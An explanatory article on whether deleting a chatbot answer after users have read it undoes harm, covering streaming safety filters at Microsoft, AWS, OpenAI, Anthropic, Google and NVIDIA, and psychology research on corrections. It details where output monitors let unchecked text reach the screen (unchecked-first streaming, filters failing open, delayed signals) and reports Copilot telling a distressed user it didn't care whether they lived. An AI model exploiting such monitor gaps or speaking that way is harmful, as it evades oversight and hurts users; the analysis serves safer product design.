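# Does retracting an AI output after the user has read it undo the harm?

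## What it means to withdraw an answer that has been shown

Withdrawing an AI output means removing or replacing a chatbot's answer after some or all of it has appeared on the user's screen. This happens because many chatbots use streaming, which displays an answer while the model is still writing it, so an automated safety check may reject the text only after the user has begun to read. The alternative is pre-display blocking, in which the product holds the text back until it passes a check. Blocking a harmful answer prevents the user from believing it, copying it or acting on it. Withdrawal may come too late to prevent this, because a user can do all three after seeing the answer for ten seconds. How much withdrawal helps therefore depends on how people respond to what they have read, as well as on the software.

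404 Media's *Microsoft's AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* describes a Reddit user who asked Microsoft's Copilot what the slang word "gyatt" means. Copilot began a correct definition (an exclamation of admiration, usually at the sight of large buttocks), stopped mid-sentence, deleted everything it had written and displayed "Hmm…let's try a different topic" without giving a reason. A slang definition can do little harm, but a user who had read a more harmful answer would also still remember it after it was deleted. 404 Media printed the deleted definition, so other people can read it too.

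### Four forms of withdrawal

Copilot used silent deletion, which removes the text without an explanation of what was wrong with it. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has done the same with political content. Fortune (2025) reported that it would begin an account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then replace it with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." The massacre happened, so a reader who took the deletion as a sign that the text was false would have been wrong. Answers can also disappear for reasons unrelated to their content. Connell (2026), a business user of Copilot, described in *Copilot Immediately Deletes Responses Before Throwing Up, "Something Went Wrong," Error* how complete answers vanished and a generic error message appeared. A reader may therefore be unable to tell whether an answer was removed because it was false, dangerous or censored,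 or because the software failed.

A notice can tell the reader why an answer was deleted. Anthropic's safety checks can stop an answer partway through, and its guide for software developers, *Refusals and fallback*, tells them to discard the partial text when that happens. The refusal can include a category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation that the application can display. A user who sees it learns that the answer was stopped as dangerous rather than wrong. Other notices explain much less. In the forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, users of Google's testing site for its models complained that the filter used to stop an answer and leave the earlier text visible, but now erased all of it and displayed "Content blocked". One reported losing a finished answer about a child eating ice cream in a café with his mother. The label shows that a filter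 acted but not which words triggered it, so it tells the reader barely more than silent deletion would.

A correction states that an earlier claim was false, ideally with the reason and the right answer. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that debunking reduces misperceptions without eliminating them, and that it works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong. The experiments described below all tested some form of correction. None tested silent deletion, so applying their results to it involves a good deal of guesswork.

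The fourth form is replacement by a better, or perhaps only safer, answer. When a check blocks a request to one of Anthropic's Fable models, the company's apps often re-run it by default on a less capable model, show a notice of the switch and label the new answer with the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Replacement does not always remove the original text. If developers turn on automatic fallback with streaming, the second model continues from the partial text, and what the user has already received stays valid.

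### Belief, reuse and action

Researchers measure the effects of a bad text on belief, reuse and action. Belief is what the reader takes to be true afterwards, including conclusions the reader keeps drawing from a claim after learning it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Reuse is when people or other software copy, cite, forward or build on the text. Action is when the reader does what the text says, such as taking a dose or running a command.

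Correcting a false belief can make it more accurate without a detectable change in related intentions or opinions. In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, Porter, Velez and Wood (2023) showed people false claims about the vaccines and, in some cases, a fact-check as well. The claims made beliefs less accurate and the fact-checks made them more accurate, but the researchers could not detect an effect of either on willingness to get vaccinated. They add that the experiment was too small to rule out modest effects. Willingness is also only a proxy for action, and the study did not track whether participants got vaccinated. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* reports a similar result from experiments in five countries, where fact-checks reduced false beliefs about the war but did not change opinions of it.

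What readers reuse can also differ from what they believe. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for it. Participants' belief in the theory rose sharply, but the mock social media posts they wrote hardly changed. A reader can equally pass on a text without believing anything new. Deletion did not stop one AI Studio user from reusing part of a role-playing story. The user had recorded the screen during the session, recovered a passage that the filter had erased, and posted a translation of it on Google's forum.

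### What undoing means for each kind of harm

Most of the research covers false claims. Undoing a false claim means returning readers to the beliefs they would have held without it, which may already be inaccurate. In a study by Porter and colleagues, 36% of participants who saw neither the claim nor the fact-check agreed that mRNA vaccines permanently alter DNA. If a chatbot repeated the claim and raised that figure, withdrawal would undo the harm by bringing it back to 36%, without having to achieve the much harder task of reducing it to zero.

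Persuasive or distressing text may contain no false statement to correct. Fortune (2024) reported that Copilot told a user who claimed to have PTSD that it didn't "care if you live or die." Undoing persuasion means returning the reader's attitude to what it was before. Undoing distress means that the feeling passes and leads to nothing worse, though the reader has still felt it in the minutes before the removal. After a distressing message, a kind replacement would plausibly help more than a blank space, which a person in a bad state might read as a second rejection.

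Private or defamatory statements mostly injure someone other than the reader. A defamatory statement is false and damages a person's reputation, so a correction is a suitable remedy if it reaches everyone who read or heard the original. If a chatbot instead reveals a true private fact, such as someone's home address, a message explaining the mistake would only confirm that the address was right. Undoing the disclosure would mean that nobody who saw the address could still find or use it. Deletion at least keeps later readers of the same conversation from seeing it.

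Some withdrawn answers contain accurate know-how that could help someone cause serious harm. Anthropic's checks on its Fable models, for instance, cover offensive hacking techniques and a large fraction of the biology questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. Undoing the harm would mean that the reader can no longer do what the answer taught, either because they have forgotten it or because too little of it appeared before it was cut off. A correction can't help, since the danger comes from the information being accurate, and readers can take a notice that names the hazard as a hint that the instructions were worth removing.

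### The share undone

A single ratio puts these cases on one scale. Let L be the harm when the text appears and stays up, W the harm when it appears and the product withdraws it, and N the harm when the reader never sees it. The share undone, U, is

U = (L − W) / (L − N)

U is the harm that withdrawal removed, divided by all the harm that showing the text caused. If U is 0, withdrawal changed nothing, and if U is 1, readers ended up as though the text had never appeared.

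In an invented example, a chatbot answer contains a false medical claim. Out of 100 readers, 60 believe the claim if the answer stays up, 35 if the product withdraws it, and 10 if they never see it. Showing the answer therefore adds 50 believers and withdrawing it removes 25 of them, so U = 25/50 = 0.5. Checking the answer before display and blocking it would also have prevented the other 25.

Each outcome needs its own U, because the same withdrawal might score 0.5 on belief and close to 0 on reuse. U measures the share of harm undone, not the amount, so undoing half of a large harm can matter more than undoing all of a small one, despite the lower U. U has no usable value when showing the text had no measurable effect, as with willingness to vaccinate in the ten-country experiment, because the denominator is then indistinguishable from zero.

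U can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative if withdrawal makes things worse, for example by drawing attention to the text. It is above 1 if the correction leaves people better off than if the whole episode had never happened, as some experiments have found. On the four-point scale that Porter and colleagues used, false claims lowered accuracy by 0.09 and fact-checks raised it by 0.16, which makes U about 1.8. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the chatbot raised belief in the conspiracy by 13.6 points out of 100, and the correction then lowered it by 19.2, which makes U about 1.4. That experiment had no control group that didn't talk to the persuasive chatbot, so the calculation has to use the starting level of belief as N. This is reasonable because earlier work with the same set-up found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something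 unrelated.

Both results come from unusually thorough corrections. Porter and colleagues used professional fact-checks, and participants could not skip straight past the videos. Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, then gave them a second AI conversation that rebutted its false claims. Participants learned things from these corrections that someone who never saw the claim would not know. Silent deletion gives readers no new information, so there is little reason to expect it to score above 1 on belief.

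### Why a study needs all three groups

The researchers in the invented example need all three groups to measure how much of the harm withdrawal undid. If they had compared only the readers who kept the text with those who lost it, they would know that withdrawal cut the number of believers in 100 from 60 to 35, but not how many would have held the belief anyway. Withdrawal would have undone all the harm if that number were 35, but only 42% of it if the number were zero. If they had instead compared only the withdrawn group with people who never saw the text, 35 believers against 10, they would know that some harm survived but not how much there had been to begin with. Withdrawal would have undone almost none of the harm (U = 0.04) if 36 readers in 100 held the belief when the text was left up, and two thirds of it if 85 did.

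A dispute over corrections of science misinformation shows how much confusion this can cause. A 2023 meta-analysis of 75 studies by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin found that attempts to debunk such misinformation were unsuccessful on average. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average mixed two different comparisons and that other researchers were citing it as proof that corrections barely work. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the method but agreed that corrections have an effect, which they put at 0.39 standard deviations compared with leaving the claim uncorrected.

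Comparing L with W shows how much the correction removed, and comparing W with N shows how much it left behind. The disputed average counted the first difference as positive and the second as negative, so it is zero when the two are equal, which is when U is 0.5. The invented example, with 25 believers removed and 25 remaining, would score exactly zero. An average near zero is therefore roughly what one would see if corrections undid half the harm, not if they had no effect. The match is only rough because the two sets of figures came largely from different experiments.

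Chan and Albarracin considered taking a ratio of the two effects, but the data did not allow it. Only 28% of the experiments provided both comparisons, while 45% had just the first and 27% just the second. Judging by which results were missing from the literature, they also suspect that researchers who study correction tend not to publish corrections that failed, and that researchers who study lingering belief tend not to publish cases where little belief lingered. These gaps may bias the picture in opposite directions.

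Calculating a ratio from separate experiments does not work well either. *Debunking*, an earlier meta-analysis by Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), gave ranges for all three quantities: 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations for the effect of showing misinformation, 1.14 to 1.33 for what debunking removed, and 0.75 to 1.06 for what persisted. Within one experiment the last two should add up to the first, but here even their highest values add up to only 2.39. U ranges from 0.37 to 0.64, depending on which figures go into the fraction.

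These groups are missing partly for ethical reasons. Researchers who show people misinformation have an obligation to retract it at the end, as *Debriefing works* notes, and a general statement that some of the material was false is usually not enough. (Fewer than a quarter of recent misinformation papers reported a specific debriefing.) Researchers can therefore leave a group uncorrected for an hour but hardly for a month. Porter and colleagues had all three groups on the first day, but then gave a fact-check to everyone who had seen a false claim, so no uncorrected group remained when they followed up in seven of the countries two weeks later. They could still compare corrected people with people who had seen nothing, and the corrected group's lead in accuracy had shrunk from 0.08 points to 0.03. The follow-up could not show whether the false claims would have faded just as fast without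 the fact-checks.

Other researchers leave out the group that never sees the mistake because they are asking a different question. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, studied who should correct a chatbot's mistake. All 120 participants saw the mistake and received a correction from the chatbot itself, an "expert" chatbot or a web page. Participants rated their belief in the mistake before and after the correction, and it fell by about the same amount in each case. Without a group that never saw the mistake, we cannot tell from the ratings whether the corrections undid most of the harm or a small part of it.

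## How text reaches the screen before it has been checked

In the experiments above, participants generally saw all of a false claim before anyone corrected it. A chatbot user may see much less, because some products withdraw an answer within seconds of displaying it. How much the user reads first depends on where the safety check runs between the model and the screen, and on how quickly the application acts on the result.

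### From the model to the screen

A language model runs on its provider's servers and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The servers send the text over the internet to the application, which is the website or app that the user sees. OpenAI runs both the model and the application for ChatGPT, but it also sells other companies access to its models for use in their own applications. A bank's customer service chatbot may use a model that the bank does not run.

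According to *Streaming API responses*, OpenAI's guide for outside developers, the company's servers by default write the entire answer before sending any of it. If a developer turns on streaming, the servers instead send the answer in a series of small messages, and the application adds each piece of text to the screen as it arrives.

The safety check is often a separate model, called a classifier, that labels text as acceptable or harmful. Developers can run it on the user's request, on each chunk of the answer before releasing it, on the answer while the user is reading it, or on the finished answer. Many products combine several of these.

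### Checking the request

Checking the request can prevent a harmful answer from being written. Microsoft's *Content filtering* explains that Azure OpenAI Service, which Microsoft's business customers use to access OpenAI's models, returns an error instead of an answer if its filter rejects the request.

A check on the user's request does not always finish before the model starts answering. OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that the company's toolkit for building AI agents starts the check and the model at the same time by default, to reduce delay. By the time the check rejects the request, the model may already have written text or used a tool. Developers can change this setting so that the model waits for the check.

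The bigger limitation is that a request check runs before the answer exists. A harmless question about headache tablets can produce an answer with the wrong dose, and only a check on the answer could catch that.

### Checking each chunk before release

An application can stream an answer and still check it before display. In Azure's default mode, the server collects a stretch of text, runs the filter on it, and then either releases it or stops with an error, repeating this until the answer ends. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers the same arrangement on Bedrock, its service for running AI models. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls it synchronous mode, because the text waits for the check. The answer reaches the user in bursts instead of word by word, with a short delay for each check.

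A filter that checks each chunk before display can block a chunk that fails, but the user has already seen the earlier chunks, and the harm may be spread across several of them. If one chunk describes a crime without saying who committed it and the next names an innocent person as the culprit, blocking the second could prevent the defamation. Blocking the second chunk would also work if the name came first and the accusation second, because the user would see only the name. But if the first chunk contained a strong hint that became an accusation only in light of the second, the user would already have seen the hint by the time the filter blocked the second.

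OpenAI warns developers that partial answers can be harder to evaluate than complete ones. NVIDIA's toolkit for adding safety checks partly addresses this by giving each check some of the preceding text. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* sets the default chunk at 200 tokens and carries 50 tokens over from one chunk to the next. This helps the check recognise a harmful passage that straddles two chunks, but it can't retract the part that the user has already received.

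Text checked in chunks can also be sent before it is checked. NVIDIA's toolkit has a setting called "stream_first", on by default, which sends each chunk to the application before checking it. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, a 200-token chunk could deliver about 150 words of harmful text before the check on it began.

A filter can also fail to run. As of 2024, if Azure's filter was down or too slow, the service completed the request without filtering and put an error message in the response. Microsoft told developers to look for that message. An application that didn't look for it would show unchecked text even in the mode that normally blocks harmful text before display.

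### Checking while the user reads

In asynchronous mode, text can appear on screen before the checks on it finish. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes two options for the company's guardrails software. By default, all the checks finish before the user sees anything. With streaming on, the user sees the answer while the checks on it run, and OpenAI warns that violating content "may briefly appear" before they trigger. It recommends streaming for low-risk applications where speed matters, and the default where a company must be able to show that it followed the rules.

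AWS gives a similar warning about asynchronous mode on Bedrock. The service sends each chunk as soon as it is available, scans it in the background, and blocks later chunks once it finds something inappropriate. Developers cannot use this mode to mask sensitive information, for example by replacing a phone number with a placeholder. AWS does not say why, but the likely reason is that the number would already have reached the user.

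Microsoft is the only one of these companies that quantifies the delay. It guarantees that Azure's asynchronous filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, after which the stream stops. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the words start to arrive immediately. The filter identifies them as protected material. Its result covers characters 65 to 1,056 of the exchange, so the application had received those 991 characters before the stream stopped.

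Microsoft at first limited this mode to customers who applied and had an approved use, such as summarization or writing assistance (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). It seems to have become much more widely available since, as a mirrored copy of a newer Microsoft guide, *Content streaming*, lists it as open to all customers, with the same limit of about 1,000 characters. The guide suggests it for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

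Anthropic's checks can also interrupt a stream on Claude 4 and later models. However, *Handle streaming refusals*, the company's guide, does not give a maximum delay like Microsoft's, so developers cannot tell from it how much harmful text might reach the user before the stream stops.

OpenAI can block an answer before the user sees any of it or interrupt it partway through. For a user who may be breaking its rules, OpenAI can delay the stream while it runs additional checks, and if they fail, the user sees no text. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells ChatGPT users that an extra check may slow down or block an answer on these subjects. But for business customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, its *Cybersecurity checks* warns that an error may arrive in the middle of a stream. By then their users may have read part of the answer.

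### Checking the finished answer

A check on the finished answer can consider all of it, including later sentences that change the meaning of earlier ones. But whether the check happens before the user reads the answer depends on how the application displays text. For example, OpenAI lets developers request an answer together with moderation scores, which estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. Without streaming, the answer and scores arrive together, so the application can check the scores and block the answer before showing it. If the application instead displays the answer as it streams in, the scores arrive only after the full answer is on screen, and the application can only withdraw it.

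### Who deletes the text

A provider can stop sending text to another company's application, but only the application can remove text that has already arrived. Microsoft strongly recommends that applications using the asynchronous filter read the filter's messages and take further safety measures, such as redacting the text. Its newer guide advises developers to choose the default mode if their application cannot remove text after displaying it. According to AWS, Bedrock blocks later chunks but leaves the earlier ones to the developer. OpenAI tells developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy, so an application can receive a high score for harm and still display the answer.

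Developers can easily miss the signal to delete text already on the screen. An Anthropic refusal arrives as a normal, successful response, and Anthropic warns that software monitoring only errors will not detect it. Such software would probably leave a partial answer on the screen as though it were complete.

A retraction also has to delete two copies of the text, the one on the user's screen and the one in the conversation history that the application sends back to the model with the next message. Anthropic requires developers to reset the history after a refusal, by removing or rephrasing the offending turn or by clearing the history entirely, because otherwise the refusals will continue. Its sample code empties the history but doesn't clear the screen, so if a developer copied it without adding that step, the user could still read the text.

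When automatic fallback is used with streaming, a second model continues from the first model's partial text, so developers leave that text in place. The application receives a marker where the models change. Anthropic tells developers to keep the text from both models in the history when the user sends another message. Without streaming, the service omits the first model's partial text, and the second model answers without seeing it. Whether the user sees the first model's text therefore depends on whether the answer is streamed, not on what the text contains. Keeping the text is sensible if the classifier stopped the answer before it reached anything dangerous. If the dangerous part had already appeared, the fallback would leave it in place and add to it.

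Developers who use Google's models have to make similar decisions. In the forum thread *'finish_reason': 'SAFETY'*, one developer asked what to do when a safety stop cut off a document partway through. Someone replied that it was up to the developer. The application could erase everything, which the person said Google's own Gemini app does, keep the text and add that it could not continue, or start again with a different prompt.

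### How much the user reads in the exposure window

Microsoft's 1,000 characters sound like a lot, but a user can read very little of them before the signal arrives. Assume that a word takes up six characters including the space, that the application displays 60 words a second, and that the user reads 238 words a minute, or about four a second. Then 1,000 characters is about 167 words. They appear in 2.8 seconds and would take 42 seconds to read. If the harmful text comes at the start of the answer and the application deletes it as soon as the signal arrives, the user has read about 11 words:

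words read = words displayed × reading speed ÷ display speed = 167 × 4 ÷ 60 ≈ 11

The device has received and displayed all 167 words, but the user has read only a fifteenth of them. The number of words read matters most in forming a false belief, but the number received can matter more if the text is reused. Software doesn't need the 42 seconds a person takes to read 167 words, and an AI agent may act on an instruction before a person would have finished reading it.

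Eleven words can be enough to do harm, as in "It is safe to take double the dose on the label." A user may also take in a number or a name at a glance, without reading the words around it.

The result depends heavily on how fast the text is assumed to appear. At 20 words a second, the same 1,000 characters would take about eight seconds to appear, and the user would read 33 words in that time. If the text appeared only as fast as the user could read it, the user would read all 167 words. A limit measured in characters therefore protects readers better when the text appears faster, because they have read less of it when the limit is reached.

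Where the harmful text begins in the answer also matters. If it begins after 300 harmless words, the signal arrives by word 467, less than eight seconds into the answer. A user reading from the top would be at about word 31 and would never reach the harmful part. A user who skipped ahead to the newest lines, perhaps to find a recommendation or a piece of code, could see it straight away.

All these figures assume that the application deletes the text immediately. Each second of delay gives the user time to read another four words, and if the application ignores the signal, the text stays on the screen.

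When a check finishes later, the user has much more time to read the unchecked text. The table applies the same assumptions to an 800-word answer with a false claim in its first sentence.

| When the application learns of the problem | Time since the answer began to appear | Words displayed | Words read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it releases the first chunk | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 characters into the answer | 2.8 seconds | 167 | 11 |
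| At the end of the answer | 13 seconds | 800 | 53 |
| After a slow review | 5 minutes | 800 | 800 |

In the last case, the user finished reading more than a minute and a half before the withdrawal. This could easily happen if an application sends flagged answers to human reviewers, which is one of the uses OpenAI suggests for its moderation scores. Deleting the answer would still stop the user from rereading it.

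Spoken answers give the check more time because speaking takes longer than generating the transcript. In OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, the default is to check the transcript every 100 characters as the model produces it. At 150 words a minute, 100 characters take almost seven seconds to say, so the check can often cut off unsafe words before the user hears them.

A text application could copy this by displaying words at reading speed while receiving them at full speed. Under the assumptions above, the signal would then arrive before any harmful text appeared, unless that text began within the first dozen words. But people who skim would have to wait for text that their device had already received.

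## Why a withdrawn claim goes on shaping what readers think

Deleting a false claim from the screen does not remove it from the memory of a user who has read it. Psychologists have studied the effects of corrections since the 1980s, usually by giving people a short news story, correcting one detail and then asking questions about the events. Many people keep using the detail in their answers even though they remember that it was false. The best-known demonstration of this continued influence effect is a set of experiments about a fire in a stationery warehouse.

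### The warehouse fire

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan presented the experiments at conferences in 1992 and 1993, though later researchers usually cite their 1994 journal article. They adapted the story from an earlier study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. In *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992), 64 students read a booklet of 13 short messages, one to a page, without turning back.

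The messages report the fire as it develops. A security guard smells smoke, and the fire is soon out of control. The fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet. In the fifth message, a police investigator named Lucas passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Firefighters then describe thick, oily smoke and intense heat. There are explosions, and toxic fumes put two firefighters in hospital. Lucas corrects his earlier message in a second one, saying the closet was empty before the fire. A supervisor lists what the warehouse contained, such as paper, envelopes, pencils and photocopiers.

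One group read the correction immediately after the claim. Another read it near the end, after reading about the smoke, explosions and fumes. A control group never read the claim, because in their version Lucas reported from the start that the closet was empty.

Participants then wrote a summary of the story, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions asked about facts in the messages. Another ten, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" or "For what reason might an insurance claim be refused?", required inferences. The last two asked whether participants had noticed any corrections. A coder who did not know which group each person was in counted the answers that fitted a story of carelessly stored paint and gas.

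The control group gave an average of 1.3 such answers, compared with 3.5 in the group with the late correction and 4.0 in the group with the immediate correction. The difference between the two correction groups was not statistically significant. Forgetting doesn't explain the result, since everyone in the late group and 91% of the immediate group mentioned the correction, and the pattern was the same when the few who didn't were left out.

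Until then, a common explanation had been that people draw conclusions from a claim before anyone corrects it and cannot later track down and revise them all. That cannot easily account for the immediate group, who read about the smoke, explosions and fumes only after learning that the closet was empty. It seems that they went back to a claim they knew to be false in order to explain things they learned afterwards. (Johnson and Seifert did not measure what participants inferred in the moment between the claim and the correction, so they could not completely rule out the older explanation.)

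This suggests that once a user has read a false claim, deleting the answer quickly may help little more than deleting it later. A fast safety check may still remove the answer before the user reaches the claim. The experiment cannot show how much either correction helped, however, because every participant who read the claim also read a correction.

### Another cause for the fire

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, added the missing group and tested why the claim had so much influence. In the first of two experiments, 61 students read one of three versions of the story. In one, the closet held paint and gas. In another, Lucas later corrected this claim. In the third, the closet was empty, but a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders, and its manager raised the alarm.

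Participants who read the uncorrected claim gave an average of 3.88 answers that fitted the paint and gas story, and those who read the correction gave 3.40, which was not significantly fewer. Those who read about the shop gave only 1.13. When asked directly, 80% of them could remember what the shop sold, but they rarely used it to explain the fire. Apparently, having paint and gas in mind led readers to blame them only when the story also made them a plausible cause.

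The second experiment, with 81 students, tested whether people would abandon the claim if they had another explanation. Some participants read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums, which pointed to arson. The table gives the average number of answers that fitted the paint and gas story. It also gives the number of times participants mentioned paint or gas in their summaries and questionnaires without contradicting the claim.

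| What participants read | Answers fitting the paint and gas story | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| The same claim, then a correction | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| The same claim, then a correction and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Closet empty from the start, with evidence of arson | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The correction alone barely changed participants' answers, although 95% of those participants remembered it. Participants who also read about the rags and drums relied on the false claim much less. They gave almost as many answers about arson as people who had never read about paint and gas (4.00 against 4.33). Fewer of them remembered the correction (75%), so better memory of it cannot explain why they relied on the false claim less. They still mentioned paint and gas about as often as people who had read no correction.

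### Explanations for the effect

Johnson and Seifert propose that readers try to build a coherent account of events, and that a correction can leave a gap in it. Without the paint and gas, nothing in the warehouse explains the oily smoke and explosions. Readers then fall back on the false claim because they have no better explanation. Both 1993 experiments support this. A claim with no causal role had little influence, and a causal claim lost much of its influence when readers had another explanation to replace it.

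Reasons that people construct for themselves can also outlast the evidence that prompted them. *(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Connor Desai, 2018) describes a 1985 experiment in which participants saw data linking firefighters' ability to their willingness to take risks. Many still believed in the link after the researchers explained that the data were fictitious. The arguments participants had available to support the link accounted for about half of the surviving belief. *Debunking*, the 2017 meta-analysis by Chan, Jones and colleagues, likewise found that corrections worked less well when people had come up with reasons supporting the false claim. The gap that a retraction leaves in people's account of events cannot be the whole explanation, because participants who could blame arson still often mentioned paint and gas.

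Readers may also fail to think of the correction when they need it. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes two accounts of how this could happen. According to the selective retrieval account, people can remember a claim without its correction, but remembering the correction also brings back the claim. According to the integration account, a correction works only if people think of the claim and the correction together and understand that the correction invalidates the claim.

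The high rates of recall in the warehouse experiments seem to be evidence against a failure of retrieval, but they don't rule one out, because a question about corrections reminds people that there was one. When asked about the explosions, people may think only of things that explode. The immediate correction is stronger evidence against the integration account. It should have made the two messages especially easy to connect, but it did not reduce reliance on the claim.

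Forgetting probably matters more as time passes. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) reports that people update their beliefs extremely well at first but rarely sustain the change, and that memory failure predicts the return of the false belief. Johnson and Seifert tested people within a single session of about 50 minutes, so their results give little evidence about what people believe over the following week.

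A claim's familiarity could affect people even when they remember the correction. A claim that comes to mind easily can feel true, and people may use it without checking where it came from. Participants remembered the paint and gas in the shop across the street without blaming them for the fire, which is evidence against the simplest version of this idea. But Connor Desai found that people referred to a false claim even if they had read it only as part of the correction. The wording of a notice therefore matters, because a user who missed the original claim could pick it up from the denial.

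The discomfort of reading a correction may also lead people to keep relying on the false claim. Mark Susmann and Duane Wegener reported in 2021 that corrections produced psychological discomfort, and that people who felt more of it were more likely to keep believing and using the claim. That link could also appear if doubting a correction made people uncomfortable. In a further study, the researchers therefore changed how participants interpreted the discomfort, and this changed how much they relied on the claim, which is better evidence that discomfort is a cause. This finding is compatible with the gap explanation, since part of the discomfort may come from having an account of a fire that no longer explains the explosions.

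### When doubting the correction is reasonable

All these explanations treat continued reliance on the claim as a mistake, but readers may have good reason to doubt a correction. Lucas first reports that the closet held paint and gas, then later reports that it was empty, without explaining the error. The fire also behaves much as it would if the paint and gas had been there.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that Lucas's second message is correct. The odds that the closet held paint and gas are then 1 to 9. If oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes are six times as likely in a fire with paint and gas as in one without, the odds become 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. The numbers are invented, but they show how someone could mostly trust the correction and still reasonably suspect that paint and gas were involved.

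Studies of mock juries suggest that people can disregard information when they have a good reason to think it is unreliable. Connor Desai describes a 1997 experiment by Kassin and Sommers in which jurors learned of wiretap evidence and then had to ignore it. Jurors who were told that the recording was inaudible returned guilty verdicts at the same rate as jurors who had never learned of it. The rate was twice as high among those told that the police had obtained it illegally. An illegal recording can still be accurate, so these jurors understandably took it into account. Silent deletion similarly gives users no reason to think that the deleted text was false, and they may decide that the company found it embarrassing or dangerous.

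Distrust of the correction is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. Connor Desai tested corrections that explained how the error happened, which should make them more believable, and found no evidence in several stories that they reduced reliance on the false claim. According to *Vaccination against misinformation*, people also tend to believe misinformation more than corrections, whoever issues them.

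Connor Desai replicated two of the effect's main findings online, but in later experiments false claims kept their influence in some stories and not in others. She concluded that researchers had relied on a few unrepresentative stories and still poorly understood when the effect occurs. The evidence about false accusations is also mixed. *Did he or didn't he?* suggests that a corrected accusation may keep affecting people's impression of someone only when it fits what else they know about that person. If so, a chatbot's false claim that an accountant committed fraud might be harder to undo when the rest of the answer truthfully describes the accountant's debts.

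### How much influence remains on average

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give very different impressions of how much influence remains after a correction. *Debunking* covered 52 experimental samples with 6,878 participants and put the remaining effect at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of only r = −0.05.

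The two results use different units. The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, and an effect of 1 means that the averages of two groups differ by that amount. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and its minus sign here means that the correction did not completely remove the effect of the misinformation. For two groups of equal size, r converts to standard deviations as follows:

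d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

Ignoring the sign, 0.05 becomes about 0.10 standard deviations. The remaining effect in *Debunking* is therefore still roughly seven to eleven times as large.

Both figures measure the effect that remains after a correction, which is the difference between W and N in the formula for the share undone. *Debunking* also reported that corrections removed 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, the difference between L and W. Corrections can remove a large effect and still leave a large one if the misinformation's initial effect was very large.

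This seems to have happened in the experiments that *Debunking* covered, where showing people misinformation had an effect of 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, even the lower figure means that about 99% of people who read a false claim would score above the average of those who hadn't. Effects this large are plausible when researchers invent an event, because participants know only what they have just read about it. People already have beliefs about vaccines or a well-known politician, so a false claim about either usually has much less effect.

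The two meta-analyses could therefore find different amounts of remaining effect even if corrections undid the same share of the initial effect in both. A correction that undid two thirds of the initial effect would leave 1 standard deviation if that effect was 3, and 0.1 if it was 0.3. Walter and Tukachinsky's small average remaining effect does not by itself show that corrections undid nearly all the harm.

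Averaging can also hide differences between studies. Some corrections, such as the vaccine fact-checks that Porter and colleagues tested, leave people with more accurate beliefs than if they had never seen the claim. In an average, these results cancel out others in which a false claim kept much of its influence. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less successful when people had seen the claim repeatedly or heard it from a credible source, and more successful when the corrections were coherent or came from the source of the original claim.

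The size of the original effect also matters within single experiments. In the first study in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative misinformation by about the same amount. But negative misinformation had affected attitudes more strongly, so the corrections undid a smaller share of its effect and some of its influence remained.

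### The dispute over science misinformation

In the dispute described earlier, Chan and Albarracin disagreed with Butler and colleagues about which of these quantities to report. Butler and colleagues noted in an early draft of their objection that the original 2023 version of Chan and Albarracin's meta-analysis contained 205 effects, averaging 0.19 standard deviations. After Chan and Albarracin fixed errors in how they had calculated some effects, the number of effects rose to 245 and the average fell to 0.11.

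Joseph Simmons, a behavioural scientist, independently objected to averaging what corrections removed with what they left behind. *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) compares this to averaging the five pounds someone lost on a diet with the five they hoped to lose but didn't, and concluding that the diet had no effect.

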